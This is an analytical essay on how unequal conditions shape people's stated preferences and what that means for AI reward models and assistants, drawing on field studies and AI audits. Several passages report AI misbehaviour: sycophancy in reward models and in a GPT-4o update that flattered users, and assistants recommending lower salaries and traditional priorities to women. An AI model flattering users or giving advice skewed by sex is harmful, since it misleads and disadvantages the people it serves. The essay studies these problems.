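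However, which results count as competent depends on the user's goal. In Kazeev and Phan's example, we could judge advice about education by its effects on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and the floor does not specify which to use. If Vasanti wants to keep her husband calm, advice that calms him is competent, but the same advice may be incompetent if she wants to be safe. An assistant that met the floor would correct her if she wrongly believed that the police could do nothing, but it would not discount a goal she had formed by giving up on a better one.

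Kazeev and Phan identify a danger for systems that optimise objective outcomes. People who overestimate a treatment may be more likely to take it, so a system rewarded for good health could learn to exaggerate the treatment's benefits. Similarly, a system rewarded for women's safety might exaggerate the danger to get Vasanti to leave. If honesty were only one score among several, a large enough gain in safety would justify the lie, so Kazeev and Phan make honesty a limit. The assistant may choose what to emphasise and when to raise it, as an honest doctor would, but it may not invent anything. The same limit would suit any of the welfare standards above.

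They also face the charge of cultural bias, since critics may see the floor as a product of the Western Enlightenment. They accept that their defence of it comes from a tradition, but reply that its structure matters more than its origin. Accuracy depends on how things are, but they think values such as gender roles have no external benchmark and can only be added up from what people believe.

This contrast is less sharp for welfare. Researchers can measure malnutrition and injuries about as objectively as they can measure forecasting errors. They cannot establish by measurement that malnutrition is bad for someone who accepts it, or that accuracy is worth having. A developer who accepts external benchmarks for the floor could add basic health to it on similar grounds.

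Kazeev and Phan's example of violence against children suggests that they may need a standard of what is good for people, whatever those people want. They cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. Physical punishment at home remains lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a filter for unlawful conduct will often not exclude it. An accurate assistant would tell parents that it harms children's development and mental health. But a parent could accept those facts and still care more about obedience. That parent has made no factual error, and a competent assistant would serve the parent's goal unless the developer had also decided that the child's health should limit it.

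## How far unequal conditions change what people choose and say

All of these filters assume that unequal conditions change what people want, or at least what they choose and say. Researchers have tested this by comparing people's reports with measured conditions, and by observing what happens when conditions or influences change. They usually find a shift, often a modest one. The right correction depends on what has shifted, which is harder to determine.

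### Four readings of a shift

Suppose women at kilns like Jayamma's say they are content with a wage that women in a nearby town would refuse. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Reading | What is going on | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed goal | The women no longer want higher pay | A reason to discount a want that the learner has inferred correctly |
| Changed belief | They want higher pay but think women like them can't get it | Accurate information, or a learner that allows for the false belief |
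| Fear of sanctions | They want higher pay but expect punishment if they ask | A safe way to ask, or a learner that counts the expected punishment as a cost |
| Changed way of answering | They want higher pay but give the answer that seems proper, or mean less by "content" | Better questions, or a rule for translating the answers |

The wrong correction can be useless or harmful. Telling a woman what men earn won't make her less afraid of the foreman. If a learner treats a sincere answer as politeness, it will infer a wish she doesn't have. Fear of sanctions is also a belief about what will happen to someone who asks, but it needs separate treatment because the belief may be true, and then protection might help where information won't.

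### Reported health and measured health

In Sen's comparison near Calcutta, far more widowers than widows reported poor health, and these reports do not seem to match people's actual conditions. The data come from a 1944 survey in the village of Singur by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) describes the survey as the country's first public health survey.

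Of the four readings, a changed way of answering seems to fit the widows' reports best. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) discusses the common observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or would answer for her family. A widow who answered for her family might have called her health good because the household was getting by. She might also have thought her ailments were normal for a widow, which would be a changed belief. Part of the gap could be real, for instance if the widowers were older.

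Sen adds that perceptions affect how people live as well as what they report. If a woman places little value on her own well-being, she is likely to get a worse share of the household's food and medical care. A system that took her modest claims at face value could produce the same unequal division.

Sen later extended the argument about health to whole populations in *Health* (2002), an editorial in the British Medical Journal. The Indian state of Kerala had the country's highest literacy and longevity, but also by far its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where people died younger and had poor schools and clinics, had one of the lowest rates. In disease-by-disease comparisons, Americans reported even more illness than Keralans. Sen's explanation is that people with education and medical care are better at recognising their illnesses, whereas people who lack education and care may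 mistake a treatable condition for a natural one.

Within India, however, Srinivasan and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In a 2014 national survey, people of lower social and economic status reported more illness. They also cite an earlier analysis by Subramanian and colleagues, in which people with no education had about 2.5 times the odds of reporting sickness in the past 15 days as people educated beyond secondary school. If deprivation generally kept people from reporting poor health, we would expect poorer and less educated people to report less illness. One study of Kerala did find a difference in that direction, with the highest-spending group 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest.

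These findings count against a strong version of Sen's claim but are compatible with a weaker one. Suppose 40% of uneducated people are ill and 70% of those report it, while 20% of graduates are ill and 95% of those report it. Then 28% of uneducated people and 19% of graduates report illness. The uneducated group correctly appears less healthy, but the reported gap is 9 points when the true gap is 20. There is some evidence of such shrinkage. *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* reports that gaps between rich and poor in developing countries tend to be larger for malnutrition and mortality than for people's own ratings of their health.

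Comparisons over time are difficult because the surveys changed their definition of illness. Early Indian rounds counted observable signs, such as spending a day in bed or being unable to carry on normal activities. Later rounds counted any departure from a state of well-being, as judged by the respondent, who was sometimes answering for somebody else. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that nobody has established a reliable link between self-reports and clinical examinations, which would require researchers to collect both from the same people.

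One suggested remedy is to use vignettes, in which researchers describe an imaginary patient and ask everyone to rate that patient's health, to see whether some groups use the scale differently. If uneducated respondents say that someone who struggles to climb stairs is in good health, the researchers can adjust these respondents' ratings of themselves. This corrects for differences in how people use the scale, but it won't detect a symptom that someone has failed to notice.

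Self-reports still have some authority. Sen accepts that a headache or nausea is part of the illness and not merely a sign of it. *In general, how do you feel today?*, a review of self-rated health among older people in India, describes the view that such ratings are valuable in themselves because people's perceptions largely determine whether they seek care. When a self-rating differs from what an outsider expects, the difference does not show which is wrong, as with disabled people's ratings of their lives.

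### Women as village leaders

Stronger evidence comes from cases where conditions changed for only some people. In 1993 an Indian law reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages to compare villages that had never had a reserved post with villages that had reserved it for two election cycles. In the villages with reserved posts, the gap between ambitions for girls and for boys was 25% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents. The gender gap in schooling had disappeared, and girls spent less time on housework.

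Because the law assigned leaders at random, this is good evidence that girls' ambitions depend partly on what they see around them, though about two-thirds of the adolescents' gap remained. Beaman and colleagues found no sign that young women's job opportunities had improved, so they attribute the change mainly to the leaders' example. That example can show a girl who already wants a career that she could have one, or give her the idea of wanting one. It may also make parents less likely to object, and the fall in housework suggests that something changed at home.

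*Powerful Women* (Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2009), an earlier study of the same law, separates two of these possibilities for adults. Villagers judged male and female leaders whose performance was identical. Men who had never lived under a woman leader rated the women as less effective, and this bias disappeared among men who had. Yet villagers' preference for male leaders did not change. A learner that attributed the preference entirely to a false belief about competence would have wrongly predicted that it would weaken along with the belief.

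### Two and a half years of classroom discussion

Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2021), in *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, tested a school programme designed to change pupils' attitudes to gender directly. The human rights organisation Breakthrough ran it in 150 schools, randomly chosen from 314 government schools in Haryana, the Indian state with the most male-skewed child sex ratio. Pupils, who were about 12 at the start, spent 45 minutes every three weeks or so discussing subjects such as why women cook at home while men cook in restaurants. The researchers surveyed about 14,000 pupils a few months after the programme ended and again two years later.

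They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary:

| Outcome | A few months later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Support for gender equality | +0.18 | +0.16 |
| Self-reported behaviour, such as sharing chores | +0.20 | +0.23 |
| Girls' educational and career aspirations | +0.03, not distinguishable from zero | No effect |

The first figure means that 35.4% of answers in the comparison schools opposed equality, against 29.9% in the programme schools. The programme therefore converted (35.4 − 29.9)/35.4, or about 16%, of the answers that would otherwise have opposed it. That is a substantial effect for some 20 hours of classes, though most of the opposition remained.

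The programme had no effect on girls' aspirations, but these were already high, which left little room to raise them. Before it began, 72% of the girls expected to have a white-collar job at 25, compared with 77% of the boys, although few young women in India had jobs at all. So the girls had not lowered their stated ambitions to match what women around them were doing. On every question about attitudes, girls were also less likely than boys to give the discriminatory answer. But around 60% of them agreed that a woman's most important role is to be a good homemaker. Many girls evidently held high ambitions for themselves alongside a traditional view of women.

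Fear of sanctions can explain some of the results. Girls in the programme schools became 8 percentage points more likely to support women's employment, but no more likely to think their community supported it. Among both girls and boys, the share who supported it rose by more than the share who supported it and expected no opposition. Some pupils had therefore changed their minds but still expected opposition if they acted on their new views.

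Behaviour changed less among girls than among boys. A boy can decide to wash the dishes, but a girl who wants to do less housework needs someone else to agree. Dhar and colleagues think girls faced more constraints, although the programme's effect on attitudes after two years was also smaller for girls (0.11) than for boys (0.22). A system that learned only from behaviour could easily underestimate how much the girls' wishes had changed.

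The pupils may also have learned which answers the researchers wanted. To check this, Dhar and colleagues had asked them before the programme whether they had implausibly virtuous traits, such as never being jealous of another person's good fortune. Pupils who claimed more of these traits gave more egalitarian answers in general, but the programme's effect was no larger for them. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because two years of classes could teach even a normally frank pupil what to say about women's work.

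Two tests that required action gave weaker results. Girls could apply for a college scholarship by completing and posting a form, and the share who did so was 3.1 percentage points higher in the programme schools (p = 0.07, so if the programme had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100). Pupils could also phone in to sign a petition against dowry, knowing that a newspaper would print their names. In the comparison schools 15% signed, and the programme made no statistically significant difference. The pupils may have overstated in the survey how far their views had changed, or they may have meant what they said but worried about what their families would think. Tests of unconscious associations between gender and work, or gender and positive words, also showed no effect.

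Girls who had taken part in the programme reported more sexual harassment, a result that resembles the high rate of reported illness in Kerala. Dhar and colleagues suspect that the girls had become better at recognising harassment, but cannot rule out that harassment itself increased, since the programme encouraged boys and girls to mix. If their suspicion is right, a system that used complaints to measure harm would rate the programme lower because it helped girls recognise harm.

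### Asking for less pay

Salary requests are a closer parallel to Jayamma's silence about her wage, though the people making them are much better off. Roussille (2024), in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, studied Hired.com, a recruitment site where engineers state the salary they want and firms respond with offers. Among more than 110,000 candidates, women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés. Firms offered them 2.2% less, and the difference in requested salaries accounted for all of that gap.

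In mid-2018 the site changed the form so that the box, previously empty, was already filled in with the median offer for the candidate's job title, experience and location. Roussille compared software engineers in San Francisco before and after the change, using data on more than 40,000 candidates. Women began asking for 3.2% more and men asked for about the same as before. The gap in what they asked for closed, as did the gap in offers.

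The simplest explanation for women raising their requests is that they had underestimated the going rate and corrected their estimate when the new form showed them the median. Candidates could already see a chart of salaries, but its bars were $10,000 wide and it did not show the median. If women had been accepting lower pay in return for flexible hours, for example, they would have had little reason to ask for more after seeing the median. A learner that took the original requests as a measure of what people wanted would have inferred, probably wrongly, that women cared slightly less about pay.

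Roussille favours this explanation but does not consider it proven. Women might instead have taken the figure as a sign of what it was acceptable to ask for. In that case we would expect many of them to ask for exactly that amount, and they did not. But a woman could take the figure as permission to aim higher without copying it, so this evidence does not rule out the second explanation.

Women might also have feared that firms would reject them for asking for more. Roussille found no sign of such a penalty after the change. Women received about as many interview offers relative to men as before. The estimate for final job offers is less precise. About 9% of candidates received one, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.1 percentage points for women to a rise of 2.4. The change also applied to everyone at once and left women asking for no more than men, so the results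 do not show what would happen to one woman who asked for much more than her colleagues. They are even weaker evidence about a labourer whose foreman can dismiss her.

The study has no comparison group, because the site kept no record of which other candidates saw a suggested figure. Something else that changed in mid-2018 could therefore have caused the rise in women's requests. But it would also have to explain why the requests jumped at the time of the site's change, and why the effect was largest among experienced candidates, whose gap had been widest.

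Women can also end up with less when their behaviour has not adapted to unequal conditions. In *Firms Believing Women Get Less Means They Do*, Tadjfar and Wang (2025) examined job offers to Massachusetts Institute of Technology graduates. Women received about 3% less than men from the same employer for the same kind of job. Base salaries were equal, and the difference came entirely from signing bonuses, shares and similar extras. Yet among graduates who accepted similar jobs, women negotiated as often as men and gained as much from it in percentage terms.

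To find out why, Tadjfar and Wang asked 480 recruiters to predict the offers that ten candidates would receive, and randomly put a man's or a woman's name on each résumé. The recruiters, who earned bonuses for accuracy, predicted the same salary for both sexes but 4% less in extras for women. Tadjfar and Wang conclude that firms offer women less because they expect other firms to do so, which leaves women with weaker alternatives to bargain with. In their model, the gap remains even if women are better informed or negotiate more assertively.

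None of the four readings applies here, because the women's goals, beliefs and behaviour need not have changed. A system that learned from the jobs they accepted might infer that women care less about bonuses, when in fact firms had offered them smaller ones. The learner should correct its record of the options and leave the women's preferences as they are. These graduates are an unusual group, but the researchers found a similar pattern among entry-level workers across the United States, using data from a site where people share their pay.

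### Removing an influence or adding one

A shift after an intervention does not show that the earlier preference was distorted. The Haryana programme openly promoted equality, and Dhar and colleagues describe its aim as changing preferences. It gave pupils moral arguments, facts and practice in persuading their parents. Dhar and colleagues also cite research on Chinese students whose textbooks promoted the government's ideology. Those students later expressed more support for the government and more doubt about free markets. Most readers will think that the Haryana classes freed pupils from a prejudice and that the Chinese textbooks gave students one, but the two effects would look alike in the data.

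The effect in Haryana lasted two years, which is some evidence that pupils were not just being polite. It does not show that they now see more clearly, because successful indoctrination also lasts. Pupils in the comparison schools were influenced too. Their attitudes became more egalitarian between the two surveys, by enough to account for the small decline in the programme's measured effect. As in the invented case of the lower-paid post, the difference between two groups does not show which group is the better guide.

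Nearly everyone's preferences vary with their conditions, and that doesn't make them false. A girl who wants to be an engineer after seeing a woman run the council is responding to her circumstances as much as a girl who wants to stay at home after seeing only housewives.

Researchers could do more to separate the four readings. At a kiln, they could randomly assign some women to learn what men earn, others to receive credible protection against dismissal, and others to receive both. All the women would then choose in private between their present job and one that pays them the same as men. If information alone changed many choices, false beliefs would be a likely cause. If women switched only once they had protection, fear would be more plausible. Comparing their private choices with what they told an interviewer would suggest how much they had adjusted their answers. Some women would probably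 still choose the lower wage. They might have lost the wish for equal pay or prefer their present job for reasons unrelated to inequality, and the experiment would not distinguish between these explanations.

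## What trained reward models and deployed assistants do with skewed preferences

A reward model is trained on which answers people picked, with no information about the conditions that shaped their choices. Experiments on trained models show that the model does not start out neutral either, so a developer cannot assume that any skew in its scores comes from the people and look for it only there.

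### Values that a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions were about the worst thing instead.

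They then compared two groups of words that psychologists use to study values. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. On questions about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten top-scoring answers for a Gemma-based model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The Llama-based one gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based one to versions of "Love".

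The split was already there in the underlying language models. To show this, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as if it were itself a reward. If Gemma gives an answer probability p and Llama gives it q, then log q − log p is, up to a scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This difference can be huge for junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by how likely the answer is:

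$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

If p = 0.02 and q = 0.30, the score is their average, 0.16, times their log difference, 2.71, which is 0.43. A fragment with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a larger log difference, 6.91, but scores only 0.0000035. When Christian and colleagues used this score to compare a small Llama model with a small Gemma model, "Freedom" scored highest of any fragment and "Love" scored lowest of any word. They repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of models of up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

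More preference data reduces the inherited difference, but slowly. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early and then stopped changing about a third of the way through training. The two came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. A gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, with a method that preserves more of the original language model.

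These tests used one-word answers, so they don't show what the same models would reward in career advice. But the distinction between agency and communion resembles the one between a better-paid post and a lower-paid post near family. In the invented example of those two posts, a score gap of 0.847 could reflect any mixture of preference and pressure. A trained reward model may add a third component, which comes from the text its language model learned from rather than from the women's choices. To detect it, a developer could train several reward models on the same choices, starting from different language models. Agreement between them would be some evidence against such an effect, though they might all share a bias from similar text.

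Whether preference data correct an inherited value also depends on which topics they cover. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) labelled 6,501 entries from a public Anthropic dataset with one main value each. About 68% concerned finding information or gaining knowledge, 5.94% concerned well-being and peace, and 3.12% concerned justice and rights. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would include about 3,100 on justice or rights, and presumably very few on women's wages. The labels cover both rejected and chosen answers, so they show what the conversations were about more than which values the raters rewarded. Developers have since added other kinds of data.

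### Correcting a bias that researchers have named

Further training can reduce a bias once somebody has described it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that reward models tend to overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness, and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. They used a language model to write 100 pairs of answers for each feature, with the answers in a pair differing mainly in that feature, and three people judged each pair. Reward models' preferences differed from the majority judgment 39.4% of the time.

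Part of the cause was in the training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, the original annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, so a reward model could learn to treat lists as a sign of quality. On the test pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's. The models had turned weak patterns in the data into much stronger ones. If the same thing happens with advice, raters' slight preference for replies that tell women to be patient could become a strong preference in the reward model.

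To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer showed a given feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, kept the chosen answer as the winner, and trained the reward model further on these new pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. The results varied by feature:

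| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The method worked because the researchers already knew that needless jargon was a fault, could produce examples of it, and could ask people whether the corrected model's choices had improved. When Jayamma asks about her wage, a developer could use the same method to train a model against urging patience, by rewriting the rejected answers so that they urge it. But a developer who thought discontent was the problem could instead rewrite them so that they urged her to complain, and the method provides no basis for choosing between the two.

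Style is also easier to isolate, because removing the jargon from an answer about exercise doesn't change the advice, while removing the suggestion to be patient from an answer to Jayamma does.

A further difficulty is that a model scores worse on this measure when it resists flattery more than people do. Before the correction, the reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did. The extra training made them choose such answers even less often, which increased their disagreement with people. A filter for adapted preferences is supposed to depart from what some people chose, so a successful filter would also score badly if those people supplied the test judgments.

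### Fitting the reward model to each person

A single reward model can also fail people by averaging them together. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the example of a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. If the system always gives the more popular answer, 49% of users never get the one they prefer. Their alternative learns a separate reward for each person h:

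$$r_h(x, y) = \phi(x, y) \cdot w_h$$

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing answer y to prompt x, and w_h is a list of weights for how much the person cares about what each number measures. The system multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. It learns φ once, from many raters, then needs only a few comparisons from a new user to estimate that user's weights.

Barreto and colleagues tested this on simulated users, who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After only 10 comparisons from a new user, the personalised model predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. The large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the same 10 comparisons in a prompt. In a second test, existing reward models served as the users, and the personalised model matched or beat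 the ordinary ones in most cases. Neither test included real people from a minority.

Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a model's average error on its training data is likely to differ from its average error across all users. The limit approaches zero as the number of raters grows, but with a fixed number of raters it stays above zero however many comparisons each provides. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore prefer many raters with a few comparisons each. This is important for people in unusual conditions, because if no rater has worked at a kiln, the learned features may leave out something that the women there care about, and no choice of weights on those features could account for it.

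Personalisation would help the women at the kiln who disagree with the majority. Take the earlier group of 20 women, of whom 14 prefer a reply that advises patience and 6 prefer one that explains how to complain:

| How the assistant picks a reply | How often the 6 get the reply about complaining | How often the 14 get it | Replies that match the woman's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most popular reply for everyone | Never | Never | 70% |
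| Each reply as often as women prefer it | 30% of the time | 30% of the time | 58% |
| The reply each woman prefers | Always | Never | 100% |

The personalised assistant scores best, and the six women gain from it. But if some of the other fourteen prefer patience only because they have adapted, the assistant now reproduces that preference perfectly. Under the second rule, which satisfies the fewest women, the assistant would at least have sometimes mentioned complaining to them. A separate rule for adapted preferences therefore matters more when the assistant models each person more accurately.

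The model does have room for such a rule. Barreto and colleagues note that developers could add their own features, such as safety or factual accuracy. A developer could fix the weight on safety for everyone, so that it could not fall to zero for a user who had stopped caring about her safety. The developer would then be deciding that safety matters even if a user's choices suggested otherwise.

### Advice to people who have stated no preference

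Assistants often advise people without knowing what they want, and several audits have tested whether the advice then depends on the user's group. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 what salary a user should request for a junior or senior post in Denver, in five fields. The researchers changed only the user's stated sex, ethnicity or migrant status, and repeated each question 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 (27.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. The models often suggested substantially less to women than to men, and usually suggested less to refugees. The researchers then combined the traits with the highest average suggestions into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of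 40 tests.

A standard knowledge test would not have revealed this. When the same researchers told the models to answer exam questions as a member of one of these groups, only 2 of 720 comparisons differed significantly after correction for the number of tests. They also asked models to mark a user's exam answers. Wherever marking differed significantly by the user's sex, the models accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. Sorokovikova and colleagues suspect that models may be more agreeable towards groups that people usually stereotype. If that extends to advice, a woman who says her low wage is fair might hear less disagreement than a man would.

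A larger audit found similar gaps in newer models. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, analysed 86,000 requests for advice about negotiating a job offer. In the main experiment, they gave candidates identical qualifications and signalled gender only through names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men:

| | Extra salary recommended for men |
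|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, the smallest gap | $1,594 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest gap | $15,915 |
| All four models together | $5,820 |

Born and colleagues warn against relying on the combined figure, because the models differ so much. The models' agreement in direction is stronger evidence. That direction also matches the researchers' earlier experiment with open-ended questions, in which men got recommendations $2,408 higher on average.

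The models also recommended different priorities for women and men when ranking 25 items a candidate could negotiate. The odds that they gave remote or hybrid work higher priority were 2.32 times as high for women as for men, and the odds for parental leave were 2.26 times as high. They put more emphasis on company shares and relocation help for men. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The models' gender differences followed these associations closely, with a correlation of magnitude 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match.

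The candidates had said nothing about children or what they wanted, so the models supplied the priorities, whereas a sycophantic model repeats a preference the user has expressed. One defence is that the advice could be a reasonable guess, since more women than men may want flexible hours. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group's average to someone who has revealed nothing about their own wishes is still discrimination, and that workplace norms and expected childcare duties shape those wishes. They also cite research in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike once people saw what such terms cost in long-term pay. That suggests some of the difference depends on missing information, which a filter for informed preferences could address.

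Nobody in this audit acted on the advice. In Roussille's study of a recruitment site, though, women asked for more after the site showed them the median offer, so a lower suggested figure could plausibly lead them to ask for less. Born and colleagues also can't tell whether the gaps come from the models' initial training text, human feedback, or later instructions, so the audit is good evidence about assistants but weak evidence about reward models.

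*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) covers conditions closer to Jayamma's. It contains 31,734 pieces of financial advice that GPT-4o gave to invented Indian users. The model more often steered women towards cautious saving, community support and basic financial literacy, and men towards investment and starting a business. In profiles that also varied caste, GPT-4o estimated that men would have 49.4% more total resources than women after following the advice. It also gave lower estimates for members of disadvantaged castes and tribes.

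These are the model's guesses about fictional people, and some may reflect real differences in wealth. Cautious saving can be sensible advice for someone with little money. But the model had inferred that the women had less, and advice based on that inference could discourage a woman who can afford to invest.

Giving everyone the same advice would remove these gaps without making the advice neutral. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of AI-assisted career essays, a biased prompt led a model to assign stereotypically female occupations in 93.5% of essays about women. With a neutral prompt, the model treated both sexes alike but used a default associated with men. At the kiln, a developer could likewise close the gap by giving women the advice that men get, giving men the advice that women get, or telling everybody to be patient.

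### What developers publish as their aims

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the company's intentions for its Claude models and is central to their training. It tells Claude to attend to what users ask for, their deeper goals, their right to decide about their own lives, and their long-term flourishing. Claude's concern for their flourishing should be neither paternalistic nor dishonest. The document accepts reliance on Claude that users "would endorse on reflection". To serve people's well-being without imposing its own idea of what is good for them, Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life.

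OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a formal framework for how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. The February 2025 version put more weight on users' own decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should act like a "high-integrity human assistant" and help users make their own best decisions. They should not steer users with an agenda, but they should try to understand users' goals, clarify assumptions and give critical feedback where appropriate. That version also allowed a model to push back politely against a request that went against the user's best interests.

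Both companies combine several of the standards that philosophers keep apart. Suppose Jayamma asks an assistant how to stop minding her wage:

| Published aim | Kind of standard | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Meet her immediate desires (Anthropic) | Subjective, based on what she wants now | Ways to feel calmer about the wage |
| Allow reliance she would endorse on reflection (Anthropic) | Subjective, based on what she would want | Whatever kind of help she would approve of after thinking it over |
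| Draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom (Anthropic) | Relative, but across many societies | Honesty and support, without flattery or moralising |
| Give weight to her long-term flourishing (Anthropic) | Objective, if flourishing does not depend on her attitudes | Mentioning the law on equal pay or work at the dairy |
| Help her make her own best decision (OpenAI) | Mainly subjective | Information about her options, with the choice left to her |
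| Act like a high-integrity human assistant (OpenAI) | Relative to a role | Asking what she wants and questioning doubtful assumptions |

For most requests these aims are compatible, and here too an assistant could satisfy most of them by helping her feel calmer and mentioning the law once. They conflict if she says she doesn't want to hear about the law. Respect for her autonomy is then a reason to leave it out, while concern for her long-term flourishing may be a reason to say more. Anthropic asks Claude to balance such considerations, so the result depends on the model's judgment, and therefore on its training. OpenAI's rule against steering is also hard to apply here, because the kiln's owner might think an assistant that mentions equal pay is pushing an agenda, and a labour lawyer might think the same of one that doesn't.

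Critics disagree with Anthropic about where Claude's values should come from. An essay on the law and security site Lawfare describes Claude's constitution as strongly Western and liberal, centred on the autonomous individual. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration contains a right to equal pay for equal work, so it would give Claude a firmer reason to mention the law to Jayamma than the word "flourishing" does. It would also replace values chosen by a company with values that many governments have accepted.

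Publishing an aim does not ensure that a model meets it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, notes that OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users. The salary audit suggests a similar problem at Anthropic, because a Claude model produced the largest gap between men and women. An assistant that attended to each user's own goals would have no reason to recommend almost $16,000 less to a candidate with a woman's name.

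### What a direct test would require

None of these studies trains a reward model on choices people made under unequal conditions and then checks whether a filter can exclude the adapted ones. Researchers could run this test where chance has given similar people different conditions, as in the Indian villages where a law reserved some council leaderships for women. They could ask young women in villages with and without reserved posts to compare replies about work and education, and train one reward model on each group's choices. They would then filter the choices from the villages without reserved posts and retrain that group's model. If the filter worked, the retrained model should predict the choices of women in the villages with reserved posts better than the original did.

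Both reward models would have to start from the same language model, because otherwise a difference inherited from the language models could look like an effect of the villages. The number of comparisons would also matter. If 8,000 young women made 15 comparisons each, each of the two groups would supply 60,000, fewer than the roughly 100,000 that Christian and colleagues needed to make their Llama-based and Gemma-based models converge. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with several language models.

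Existing studies can stand in for parts of this test. Bharadwaj and colleagues show that further training can reduce a labelled tendency, so a developer with labelled examples of adapted preferences could try the same method. Their work gives no reason to think that a reward model would find those preferences on its own. Barreto and colleagues show how to keep a minority's choices distinct, but their simulated users had no history of deprivation. Born and colleagues come closest to testing deployed assistants under controlled conditions, but their candidates stated no preferences, so the audit can't show how an assistant treats adapted preferences.

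A small change to the audit would begin to fill that gap. Researchers could write requests from two women who have the same job and the same low wage, and who both say they don't mind the wage. The first would mention that she had turned down better-paid work nearby, and the second that no employer nearby had ever hired women for such work. An assistant that asked only the second woman whether she would take a better job if one opened up would be responding to her lack of options, since the women's sex, wage and stated preference are the same.

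## Whether every filter depends on an objective standard of welfare

A test that compares filtered choices with those of women in villages led by women treats the second group's choices as the standard. Whoever runs it has to explain why. An objectivist could argue that any good explanation will mention what is good for the women, whatever they want:

1. Records of what people choose and say do not show which preferences are distorted.
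2. A filter therefore needs a standard from outside the records.
3. Tests of information and reflection let some distorted preferences through.
4. Tests of how a preference formed cannot separate harmful from harmless adaptation unless somebody first says what is good for people.
5. No other standard can do the job.
6. So every adequate filter depends on an objective welfare standard.

Without step 5, the argument would rule out only two kinds of filter. The word "adequate" limits the argument to filters meant to catch preferences like Jayamma's acceptance of her wage. It doesn't cover a filter that only drops choices people made in haste, which needs no theory of the good life.

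### What the records leave out

Step 1 is secure. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports it in the case of behaviour, and Gabriel gives a more general reason: we cannot learn what we ought to do only from what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. A developer who learns values from data still has to decide whether to include the behaviour of people who are plainly unethical or unreasonable.

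Step 2 follows, but the outside standard may still refer to the person's own attitudes. For example, Jayamma's records cannot establish that what she would want if informed is good for her, but this standard still makes her good depend on her own attitudes.

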